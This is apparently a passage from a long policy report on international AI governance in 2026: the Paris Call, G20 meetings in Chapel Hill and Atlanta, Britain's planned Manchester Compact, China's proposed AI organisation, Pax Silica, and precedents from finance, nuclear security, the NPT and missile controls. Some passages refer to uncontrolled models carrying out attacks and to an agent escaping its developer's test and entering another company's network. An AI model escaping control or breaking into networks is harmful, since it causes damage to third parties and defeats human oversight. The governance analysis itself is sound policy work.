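The proposal has also become weaker as it has moved to more important meetings. The September signatories wanted UN members to consider a body that could set standards and enable verification. In Paris, the only new arrangement under consideration was a mechanism for cooperating on incidents, and Guterres's framework leaves each country to build its own safety system. A coalition can get a subject onto the agenda of more important meetings, but states outside the original coalition then have a say in which parts of the proposal are kept.

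### What happens if a company breaks its word?

The developers' home governments are missing from both calls, which is the obvious objection. In September Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argued that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wanted the EU and the American government to enforce existing law, including laws against hacking, and to make developers liable, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thought prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible behaviour. The American half of this plan also depends on Washington, but the EU could start its half without a new treaty.

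Supporters of the Paris Call can answer that the most important companies agreed directly, so the coalition didn't need their governments. But the coalition then has to rely on the companies' promises, and a signatory that finds during training that its model can break into well-defended networks could tell nobody.

Outsiders would first have to learn of the ability. Because the Paris signatories created no monitoring body, they would depend on a leak, a later incident or an independent test that happened to reveal it. An employee could use one of the promised whistleblower channels, but the United States has not promised one under the Paris Call, and a channel in Oslo offers limited protection to someone who works in San Francisco.

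Somebody would then have to establish that this was a breach. The duty to disclose known risks is fairly clear, but the duty to support outside evaluation applies only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration as lacking teeth, and also notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, a company and its critics could disagree about whether a test result was acceptable.

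Even a proven breach would have no set consequence. Libnanews notes that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor penalties, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. A company that broke its commitments might lose customers or face awkward questions from regulators. The commitments don't cover Google and Meta, which signed nothing.

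The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities. This commitment has force only where such standards exist, and an American developer has little to comply with at home because the federal framework is voluntary. However, Anthropic obeyed the American order of 12 June to take models offline, even though it thought the order unjustified. No group of signatories in Paris could have forced it to do so.

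Past promises don't inspire much confidence either. By the end of November, Mistral had kept neither its Seoul pledge nor its promise to report under the Hiroshima process. It was still able to sign in Paris and become the centre of Macron's industrial plans.

The coalition could write the promises into law and purchasing contracts, so that breaking them would cost companies money. It could start with the companies its members already govern, since not all ten have home governments outside the coalition. Mistral is based in France and Cohere in Canada. Macron could, without Washington's agreement, make public support for Mistral conditional on the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

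## What happens when governments shop between forums?

The governments behind the Call for Control and the Paris Call gathered their own supporters instead of waiting for a larger body to agree. This is a kind of forum shopping, which means taking an issue to the body most likely to give the outcome one wants. The term originally described litigants choosing the most favourable court, but states can also create new bodies. In *Contested Multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) distinguish between moving an issue to another existing institution and creating a competing one. By 2026 the United States was using both strategies for AI, and China was pursuing the second.

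### Chapel Hill: the chair gets its text

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026. The chair has no extra vote, but it sets the agenda, sends the invitations and leads the drafting. Because the group works by consensus, a member that dislikes the chair's draft has to object and risk being blamed for a failed meeting.

The Trump administration defined the G20's purpose in narrow economic terms and made removing regulatory burdens the first of three themes, according to Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion*. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported that by July sources were describing the agenda as hollowed out. Just before the innovation ministers met, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build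 anything to govern AI*).

The ministers met for two days in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and on 2 September they backed the 24 principles in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The principles cover a technology's development from the laboratory to the market. Ministers aim to fund basic research, cut the paperwork for grants and offer regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out a product under supervision with some rules suspended. Under the final part, which matters most for AI policy, governments should apply the existing rules for each sector, write new ones only for problems that those rules can't deal with, and count what people lose when regulation delays a useful product.

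The words "artificial intelligence" and "safety" do not appear in the 24 principles. Ministers want real-world testing, but mainly to find out whether a technology works. The principles include nothing on dangerous capabilities, incident reports or thresholds.

The ministers dealt with AI directly in a longer statement, also published by the G20 (2026), which covers public services, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. The word "safety" appears once, in a passage about using AI to compare test data from different countries. Ministers also affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. That works when the buyer is the one harmed by a bad product, but it doesn't help a company whose network an escaped agent enters during somebody else's test. Ministers also encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI",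 which could be more useful later on because it is close to what the network of government testing institutes does.

Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* and InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) both report that the ministers also agreed to avoid new regulators, but neither of the published texts has such a clause. Other members may have negotiated its removal, or the reports may reflect how American officials described the plan. The ministers did call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The second phrase leaves governments free to continue talks at the UN or elsewhere.

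The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that all the G20 nations had endorsed the principles, and Business Standard reports that these included China and Russia. The ministers described themselves more carefully, as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill". Washington did not invite South Africa, a full G20 member, to the foreign ministers' meeting in October, so Lutnick's "all" may mean only the nations that attended.

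China gave up very little by signing, because the principles don't bind anyone and each government keeps its own rules. In the same week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control AI, while Lutnick saw no reason to relax the controls on chip exports.

Some participants raised safety. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, cited the recent attacks by uncontrolled models and wanted close international coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for international standards and oversight, according to InfoCom. The ministers put none of this into the principles, which leaders are due to adopt formally at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December (The Rio Times, *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*).

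### Atlanta: same chair, no agreement

Eight weeks after Chapel Hill, the G20's foreign ministers met in Atlanta and produced no joint text. According to the Los Angeles Times' *G-20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* (2026), Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, issued a chair's statement that listed priorities such as energy and food security but recorded no agreements. Members disagreed about Russia's war in Ukraine, the American and Israeli war against Iran, tariffs, and China's conduct in the South China Sea. Diplomats said a chair's statement had long been the plan.

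AI caused only a small difficulty, over terminology. After separate talks, the United States, Australia, India and Japan issued a joint statement that referred six times to "Super Intelligence (SI)". An asterisk on each use led to a footnote explaining that the term means artificial intelligence in the other three countries.

The two meetings had the same chair and largely the same members, so the subject probably explains most of the difference. The innovation ministers could agree because their chair asked for little on a narrow topic. A government that brings frontier safety to the G20 therefore also has to choose which ministers will discuss it. Foreign ministers would discuss it alongside the war in Ukraine. Leaders also cover many subjects at once, but in Miami they could adopt the Carolina Principles as a separate document, as the G7 did with its AI text at Charlevoix in 2018.

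### Britain wants a different G20

Britain takes over the presidency after Miami. Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" on AI and offered Britain as an "honest broker", according to the Otago Daily Times article *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*.

By 30 November he had named the result the Manchester Compact and set out four guardrails to a parliamentary committee. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The last guardrail, that AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors, is much vaguer. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international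 standards before the Miami summit, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026), slightly earlier than the December date that Gill, the UN envoy, had given. Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait that long to act (Head Topics, *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*). The institute had just warned him that AI capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to oversee them.

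Burnham's larger problem is that a G20 compact needs American and Chinese consent. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis, quotes a senior figure familiar with the British discussions who wants something like a "coalition of the willing". It also reports that Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin with private talks.

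A coalition of the willing differs from a G20 compact because it can leave out countries that refuse. Britain could try for both, with a general text from the whole G20 and a stricter one from countries prepared to go further. Rishi Sunak did roughly this at Bletchley Park.

The Carolina Principles may even help Burnham a little. In them, ministers accepted new rules for problems that existing rules can't adequately address, and it is hard to name a sector regulator responsible for an AI agent that escapes from its developer's test. Germany and Australia, both G20 members, evidently saw no contradiction between the principles and mandatory testing, which their leaders called for at the UN 19 days after the Chapel Hill meeting.

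Britain has meanwhile been adding its own venues. On 4 December King Charles III received executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI, under which developers and deployers would share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the guidelines were not designed to shape future regulation.

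### An organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. At the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organization, according to Tanner and colleagues. The tentative plan is to put its headquarters in Shanghai.

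Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for countries to deepen their cooperation on innovation. Such a body would spread technology and skills, but nothing in the description suggests it would have inspectors or the power to stop a model's release. After signing an agreement of this kind, governments usually also have to ratify it before the organisation can work.

China's proposal for a permanent institution for cooperation may still be attractive, because governments put help with computing and skills ahead of safety in their submissions before the UN's Geneva meeting. At the Shanghai conference, China's economic planning agency also published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance.

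China, which is outside the network of government testing institutes, has started something similar for testing. In July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, used a Geneva summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency to invite organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. If the results were public and the methods clear, other countries could use them whatever they thought of the sponsor. But if the two sets of tests could not be compared, governments would be left arguing about which results to believe.

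China also says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. China's new organisation could do practical work that the UN can't pay for, or it could draw governments' time and money away from the UN. Which of these happens will depend on what its members ask it to do.

### Pax Silica and the supply chain

The American counterpart, Pax Silica, deals more with hardware than with models. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, the metals used in many electronic parts. Members sign a non-binding declaration.

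Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at the group's second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. The newcomers were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement, probably because most signatories don't recognise it as a state.

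Pax Silica can't make rules for its members, but it has some money. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three grants of between $1 million and $50 million each, using funds that Congress originally provided for semiconductor policy. The money is for a digital platform that would speed shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals through customs by confirming where they came from. Panama's ports will test it first. If the pilot works, other members can join.

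None of this is about frontier safety, though it might become relevant. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, so a government checking another's promise to limit training would need to know where the chips had gone. A customs platform built for speed might supply some of that information, but China would have little reason to trust one run by the US government.

The June summit also produced a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, signed by the United States and 34 other countries. Ten weeks later the United States won support for a similar message at the G20 from a group that included its rivals. Assembling friendly governments first may have made the later agreement easier.

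| | G20 in 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Pax Silica |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Led by | United States, then Britain | China | United States |
| Membership | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | 29 countries had signed by July 2026 | 24 signatories by June 2026 |
| Purpose | Economic growth | Cooperation on innovation | Secure supply chains |
| Form | Non-binding principles, with no permanent staff | Agreement to found a permanent organisation | Non-binding declaration, with American grants |

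### One central body, or many?

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions on one subject, with none in charge of the others. Raustiala and Victor introduced it in 2004 to describe the rules on plant genetic material, which came from separate bodies for farming, trade, patents and biodiversity. Similarly, in AI, the G20 can't overrule the UN, and neither can overrule Pax Silica. When their texts conflict, each government decides which to follow.

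*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other international regimes, such as trade and the environment, to assess whether one central body would be better. A central institution would have more authority over states and competing organisations. It would also be more efficient, with one secretariat to pay for and one set of meetings to attend.

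However, large institutions are slow to build and hard to change. The first round of world tariff talks, in 1947, took months among about 20 countries, whereas the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took more than seven years among over 120. A central body can also be fragile, because an industry or powerful state that gains control of it controls the whole field. And if the institution needs every member to agree, its rules may be only as strong as the least willing member will accept.

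Cihon and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on design, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than having many. They also think forum shopping can help as well as harm. It lets a government avoid a strict forum, but also lets reformers get around a blocked one, as Norway and Finland tried to do in September.

The events of 2026 cast some doubt on the argument about authority. The United States already belonged to the UN, the OECD and the G7 when it launched Pax Silica, so it wasn't acting for lack of suitable institutions. A central AI body could not easily keep a great power as a member when that power is free to leave and set up its own body. It would need to control something members would miss, such as test certificates that large customers insisted on.

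The worry about slowness looks a bit overstated, since China's organisation went from proposal to signed agreement in about a year. But one country did much of the work and the governments most likely to object stayed outside, so negotiating a body that included the United States would surely take longer.

Capture is a more serious concern. At Chapel Hill the host got most of what it wanted, and the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX attended to support faster adoption. The G20's rotating chair limits the damage, because Britain can take a different approach when it takes the chair the following year. There is no such rotation in an organisation based permanently in Shanghai or in a partnership that the State Department coordinates.

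The Carolina Principles are weak evidence that broad forums settle for the lowest common denominator, because the chair didn't want a safety text. Britain's presidency will make a useful comparison, since the membership stays almost the same and only the chair's wishes change. If Burnham also ends up with little more than voluntary cooperation and growth, breadth of membership will look like the real obstacle. A stronger text would be harder to interpret, because another year of AI-assisted cyberattacks might have changed members' minds whoever was in the chair.

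Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi (2024), in *Global AI governance*, are sceptical of ambitious new institutions. They point out that AI is central to competition between states, that international bodies already work badly, and that governments disagree about which problems come first. They would increase the capacity of existing institutions and improve coordination between them.

Their diagnosis has held up well, since the two leading powers have each put effort into a group they lead. The remedy suits some bodies better than others. The ministers at Chapel Hill acknowledged the G20's earlier AI Principles, which derive from the OECD's, so older work can survive a change of government. But the G20 has no staff to strengthen. The OECD and the testing institutes do have staff, and more money would let them test more models and check more of what companies report. China belongs to neither,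 so a stronger OECD would not bring it in and might give it another reason to build its own group in Shanghai.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues at Brookings are more comfortable with many forums. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, they argue for a distributed network in which bodies specialise, learn from one another and adjust as the technology changes. Pax Silica would fit quite well into such a network because it has one main job and a modest pilot that others could copy if it works.

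The World AI Cooperation Organization is harder to fit into a network of forums. Tanner and colleagues, Kerry among them, wrote in August 2026 of China's ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure". If that structure does the same work as the existing one but for different countries, the two are not much of a network unless something connects them.

Forums may be connected through shared members. Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica in June and backed the Call for Control in September (the EU through the Commission). Their officials can carry a testing method or a definition from one group to the other. These members can also sign a supply-chain declaration in Washington and a demand for strict testing in New York without having to say which matters more to them.

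A network is still the most realistic of the three proposals, mainly because no one has to give up a forum they like. But no one in it can make a reluctant chair take up frontier safety. Strengthening a few bodies with staff and a definite task, as Roberts and colleagues suggest, would at least keep the technical work going in years when the chair isn't interested.

### Who can afford to attend?

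Every new forum needs delegates. Tanner and colleagues cover seven major gatherings between 15 June and 25 July 2026. The G7 met at Evian, and Pax Silica met in Washington. The UN held three events in Geneva: its Global Dialogue, its forum on the information society and its telecommunications agency's AI summit. All three overlapped on 7 July. Shanghai then hosted the World AI Conference, followed by APEC's meetings on digital policy.

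A small country would have struggled to follow most of these meetings, whereas the United States can send a different team to each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry has two officials who understand AI, and that each meeting takes one of them two weeks to prepare for, attend and report on. Seven meetings would need 14 weeks of work, but the two officials have just under 12 between them in that period, even if they do nothing about AI at home.

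An official who misses the drafting will find it hard to change the text later. Nearly half the members of the Hiroshima process's Friends Group missed its Tokyo meeting in March. Some may not have been interested, but distance and staffing probably kept others away.

The most persuasive argument for a central body is that it would help states with few resources. Cihon and colleagues argue that fragmentation spreads everyone's resources thinly and harms these states most. Even a weak central institution would let a small country follow the whole subject from a single office.

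On the other hand, more forums mean more chances to lead one. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Global Dialogue, and Barbados co-hosted the Bridgetown summit. In July President Paul Kagame of Rwanda helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of about 44 heads of government, UN officials and company executives. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, whom a G7 summit would be unlikely to put first. A small state can gain a lot by picking one such forum and preparing for it properly.

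Better logistics could ease part of the remaining burden. Neighbouring countries could share a delegate, as they already share some diplomatic work, and hosts could publish drafts early and let delegates negotiate online. Holding meetings in the same city saves air fares and helps governments that already have diplomats there, provided the meetings don't overlap.

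## What happened when other dangers moved between forums?

People who want a new institution for AI often name an old one as the model, as they did in 2026 with the Financial Stability Board and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments have moved talks on other dangers from ministers to leaders and back, or from a few states to many, so there is some record of what such moves achieve. But a precedent is only useful if the conditions that made it work also hold for AI.

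### Finance: leaders take over from ministers

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors created the G20 in September 1999. According to the Banque de France, a financial crisis in Asia had just shown that they needed to include the large emerging economies. For nine years the G20 was a yearly meeting of finance officials. Andrew Cooper recalls in *Going Bigger (on Agenda) and Smaller (on Participation)* that Canada's prime minister, Paul Martin, pressed President George W. Bush in 2005 to bring the same countries' leaders together, without success.

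In November 2008, with banks failing around the world, Bush himself called the G20 leaders to Washington. The G7 and G8 left out China, India and Brazil. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in trouble, was poorly suited to this kind of emergency because of its governance rules. The G20 already had a suitable membership, so Bush didn't have to negotiate a new one during the crisis.

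Finance officials have limited jurisdiction, as the development magazine D+C points out, while leaders can put anything on the agenda. In the G20's *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), the leaders gave their finance ministers a list of reforms, the most urgent due by 31 March 2009, and promised to meet again by the end of April to review progress. They also promised not to raise new trade barriers for 12 months, a commitment few finance ministers could have guaranteed.

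The leaders met as planned in London in April 2009. They agreed to add $500 billion to the IMF's resources, create $250 billion of new reserve assets for its members, support $100 billion of extra lending by development banks and back $250 billion of trade finance. These sums make up the $1.1 trillion programme in the G20's *Global Plan for Recovery and Reform* (2009). The Wilson Center's *International Cooperation in a Time of Transition* credits the leaders' joint statements with stopping the collapse in economic confidence, but calls the later record mixed.

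Even the leaders' authority had limits. In Washington they had told their trade ministers to aim for an outline deal in the Doha Round of world trade talks by the end of 2008. The countries' interests were still too far apart, so the ministers didn't reach one, and governments never completed the round as planned.

Cooper had advised leaving the technical detail to finance ministers and central bankers, and the leaders largely did. They turned the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7's finance officials had also set up in 1999, into the Financial Stability Board. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009) describes the changes. The new board got a full-time secretary general and a larger staff in Basel, and opened its membership to the rest of the G20, Spain and the European Commission. Central bank governors,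 heads of regulatory agencies and deputy finance ministers sit on it. Members must adopt international financial standards and let other members review their progress. The bodies that write those standards report to the board on their work.

The Financial Stability Board can't force its members to act, because its decisions have no legal effect. In October 2025 its *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) found that members had nearly finished reforming the derivatives market but had still not fully adopted the Basel III rules on bank capital, on a timetable now approaching two decades. Randal Quarles, the former chair of the board who led the review, described a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation". In March 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026) said it would next look for the causes of the delays. After 17 years, the board's permanent staff was still asking members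 what they had done, but this couldn't make up for members losing interest.

The G20 acted quickly in 2008 because the crisis threatened all its leaders' economies at once. The break-ins of 2026 were alarming, but they didn't threaten every G20 economy at once, and the G20's innovation ministers responded mainly by favouring lighter regulation. An AI board could still collect and compare members' rules, as the Financial Stability Board does, though it would find little to compare in countries where testing is voluntary. The board would be more useful if members first gave a national authority the power to demand information from developers.

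### Nuclear security: four summits, then a handover

President Barack Obama's government turned to leaders for a different reason. By 2009 experts already knew how to protect uranium and plutonium from thieves, but governments often lacked the political will to pay for it. Laura Holgate, in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, explains that this is why the White House invited presidents and prime ministers. Her article is an insider's account, since she ran the preparations there.

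The nuclear security summits took place in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Forty-seven countries came to the first and 53 to the next two. The White House chose about 50 countries that together held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. Holgate described the group, which included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, as "far from like-minded". Holding the summits outside the UN let the organisers keep the group small and write their own procedures.

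Each summit produced a communiqué that everyone accepted, but its many recommendations were voluntary and heavily qualified. Countries made more specific promises separately. A country could bring a "house gift", a national pledge such as shipping uranium back to its supplier or changing a law. From 2012, groups of countries could also bring a "gift basket", a joint pledge on a subject such as smuggling or dishonest employees. A country that disliked a gift basket could decline to join without blocking the others.

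Governments reported at later nuclear security summits on what they had done. At the first summit, 30 countries promised 67 specific measures, and they had completed about 80% of them before the second, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. The number of "gift baskets", or joint pledges by groups of countries, rose from 13 in 2012 to 21 in 2016.

Counts of the national commitments made across all four summits vary widely. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) counted about 350, while Holgate gives 935, so they evidently counted different things. The amount of nuclear material removed or diluted is a better measure. By the White House's figures, governments removed uranium and plutonium from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, or diluted the uranium so that it couldn't be used in a bomb. In total, this was enough material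 for over 150 nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. More than 80 ratifications since 2009 also brought a stronger treaty on protecting nuclear material into force in May 2016.

Some of this would have happened without the summits, and the White House claimed only that they were responsible for part of it. The summits also left out military stocks, which contain most of the world's weapons-usable material. Still, the European Leadership Network attributes much of the progress to leaders needing something to show one another when they met. This is plausible because the pledges were public and the next summit was never more than two years away.

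#### Why did Russia stay away?

Russia was the only one of the 53 countries to miss the last summit. Its absence mattered more than most would have because it had the world's largest stock of nuclear material and had helped take back Soviet-supplied uranium from other countries.

Russia's foreign ministry said in November 2014 that countries had carried out most of their earlier promises and that the agenda was nearly exhausted (Reif and Horner, 2014, *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting*). It also complained that past hosts had privileges in drafting, and that small working groups were writing guidelines for the UN, the IAEA and Interpol, which have far more members. In January 2016 the ministry said the summits were imposing the "opinions of a limited group of states" (RFE/RL, *Russia Won't Attend Nuclear Security Summit In Washington*).

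An article in The Japan Times (2016) agreed that there had been little point in a fourth summit but described this as more an excuse than the reason. Relations had collapsed over Ukraine, and Kenneth Luongo, a former American energy official, told Reif and Horner that Russia had begun to wind down nuclear cooperation before that. Still, any selective AI forum should expect the complaint about small groups, and China has already made a similar one about AI.

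#### What happened when the leaders stopped meeting?

The leaders planned for the work to continue after their summits ended. In 2016 they adopted action plans for five bodies, including the IAEA, and 40 countries agreed to keep senior officials in touch through a Nuclear Security Contact Group. The IAEA had already begun holding conferences for ministers on nuclear security.

The contact group struggled to hold senior officials' interest and went dormant during the pandemic, according to Neakrase's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (2026). More ministers came to the IAEA's conference in 2020, but fewer came in 2024, when governments failed for the first time to agree on a declaration. Fifteen countries cleared out their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material during the summit years, but only two have done so since 2016.

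The change of level can't explain all of this. Before the last summit, Tabirian (2016) reported in *Global Nuclear Security Progress Stalled* that security measures had not improved since 2014 and that fewer countries were eliminating their material. The countries with small stocks and no use for them had probably eliminated theirs first. The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine later took up governments' attention. The handover also changed the membership, since all the IAEA's member states can attend its conferences. Holgate writes that many non-aligned states see nuclear security as a favour to the West, and that diplomats at the IAEA did not carry over the consensus their leaders had reached.

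Some of the work survived. The parties to the strengthened treaty agreed on a forward-looking text at their review conference in 2022, shortly after the invasion. Belgium and the United States still lead work on insider threats, and a symposium in 2024 drew participants from more than 50 countries. The work that lasted had either a legal basis or a particular country in charge, and the contact group seems to have had neither.

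The summits worked as well as they did because the remedy was known and easy to count, and governments could generally order it. A country that ships its uranium abroad no longer has it. AI has no equivalent remedy, because a developer can copy a model in minutes and experts still disagree about how to make the most capable models safe. But the system of gifts would be quite easy to use for AI. A leader could announce a law on incident reports or a budget for a testing institute, and anyone could check two years later whether it existed.

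### Non-proliferation: two powers draft, the rest bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) was negotiated in a smaller group and then opened to all countries. A committee of 18 countries in Geneva spent most of its time on the treaty from July 1965 to April 1968, according to *The Nonproliferation Treaty*. But the United States and the Soviet Union decided the two central articles, according to the PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025). Under these articles, states with nuclear weapons may not help others get them, and states without them may not try to get them.

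Even to reach a deal with the Soviet Union alone, the United States had to bargain with its allies at the same time, and its position was always a compromise between them. Some allies wanted a share in NATO's nuclear arrangements, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to the bomb.

On 24 August 1967 the two powers submitted the *Draft Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) to the committee. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* documents how long that negotiation took. New drafts followed in January and March 1968, and the General Assembly obtained several more amendments that spring.

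Other states were giving up a weapon that the drafters would keep, so they wanted something back. The final treaty gave them:

- a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and a promise of help with it
- access to any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals
- a promise by all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament
- recognition of their right to form regional zones free of nuclear weapons
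- a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working

Mexico did much to get the disarmament promise into the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, which creates no duties. Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed putting it in the body of the treaty. According to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, the American and Soviet negotiators, Adrian Fisher and Alexei Roshchin, then worked together to find wording that both governments and the rest of the committee could accept. They agreed to the proposals mainly to win support for the treaty.

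Fifty years later the treaty had 190 parties, more than any other arms control agreement, according to Bowdoin College. China and France, which already had the bomb, joined only in 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have built nuclear weapons, bringing the total to nine countries. That is a fairly good result, given how many governments had the skill to build a bomb in the 1960s.

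The treaty has done much less to restrain the two countries that drafted it. Its inspections are compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons. Its article on disarmament has no deadline, and the nuclear powers still have their arsenals.

The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a serious problem for anyone who wants Washington and Beijing to write an AI treaty and then open it to everyone. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the NPT because both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The main danger in frontier AI comes from models that American and Chinese companies are building now, so the two countries writing the treaty would have to restrain themselves. An AI treaty that copied the NPT could stop Brazil from training a dangerous model while doing almost nothing about one in California or Hangzhou.

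Inspection would also be harder. Making material for a bomb takes a large plant and a rare metal, and inspectors can measure how much of the metal goes in and comes out. Training a frontier model also takes a large site, with many specialised chips, so inspectors might be able to monitor training. Tracking the model afterwards would be much harder, because its files fit on a few portable drives.

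The way other states bargained may be easier to copy. Mexico had no nuclear weapons, but it got a clause into the treaty because the two powers needed its support. Countries without frontier developers could ask for computing power, secure access to models or warnings of incidents in return for backing a joint American and Chinese text. They should probably ask for obligations with deadlines, because the disarmament clause shows that a promise to negotiate may achieve little.

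### Missiles: a suppliers' club

In April 1987 the G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime. Members follow common guidelines and a common list of equipment, which each applies through its own export laws rather than under a treaty. The strictest controls cover rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, roughly what a country would need to deliver a simple nuclear warhead to a neighbour. Members are supposed to refuse almost all such sales. They judge less sensitive parts case by case, and tell one another about refusals so that a buyer can't just go to another member.

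The club has no secretariat, but the French foreign ministry circulates its papers. It decides by consensus, including on new members. Candidates need working export controls and a record of not selling missiles irresponsibly. The United States usually wanted newcomers to give up their own large missiles too, but it made exceptions for some, such as Ukraine. Russia joined in 1995, and India became the 35th member in 2016. China applied in 2004, but members doubted its export controls and have not admitted it.

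Because members admit countries by consensus, one member can keep a country out for reasons unrelated to missiles. Italy held up India's application in 2015, apparently because India was prosecuting two Italian marines over the deaths of two fishermen.

The regime had some successes. Argentina had been developing a missile called Condor II with Egyptian and Iraqi partners, but abandoned it under American pressure before joining the regime in 1993. But North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles or missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and Syria. In 1993 the United States concluded that China had sent missile equipment to Pakistan, even though China had promised the year before to follow the regime's guidelines. Export controls also made it slower and more expensive for countries to learn to build missiles themselves, but could not stop them.

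Drones caused a different problem because the 1987 limits also covered large ones. The United States therefore turned down customers in the Middle East, and China sold armed drones to several of them. The members could not agree to change the rules, so in 2020 the United States reinterpreted them on its own to treat slower drones more leniently.

Members also tried to involve countries outside the group. They drafted a code of conduct on ballistic missiles and opened it to all states at The Hague in 2002. More than 140 have signed up to the code, which has no legal force and mainly commits them to restraint and advance notice of launches. China, Iran and North Korea have not joined. The Hiroshima AI Process has developed in almost the same way.

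The missile club could slow the spread of missiles because most advanced suppliers were members and their goods had to cross a border. Advanced AI chips fit this model fairly well, since a few companies in the United States and allied territories make the chips and the machines needed to produce them, though Chinese companies have still got round chip export controls by renting computing power abroad. AI models fit badly because border checks don't catch downloads, and because China makes its own frontier models, so a club of like-minded countries would leave out one of the two main suppliers. Like the missile club, it would also restrict what members sell abroad but not what they build at home.

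### Private developers and a faster clock

*International AI Institutions* warns that proposals based on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much global governance has changed. Governments now tend to extend existing rules and bodies instead of creating new ones. The precedents partly support this. The G20 leaders enlarged a forum that had existed for ten years, and the drafters of the NPT assigned inspections to the IAEA, which dated from 1957. For AI, the obvious bodies to extend are the OECD and the network of testing institutes.

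Cihon and colleagues cite research showing that governments struggle to build central regimes for a new technology when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments do. They think AI closely fits both conditions.

Private ownership can't be the whole obstacle, though. Most banks are private too, and the G20 leaders admitted in their 2008 declaration that regulators in some advanced countries had not properly understood the risks banks were taking. But a bank supervisor can demand a bank's records and ultimately close it, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute usually sees a new model early because the developer has agreed to show it.

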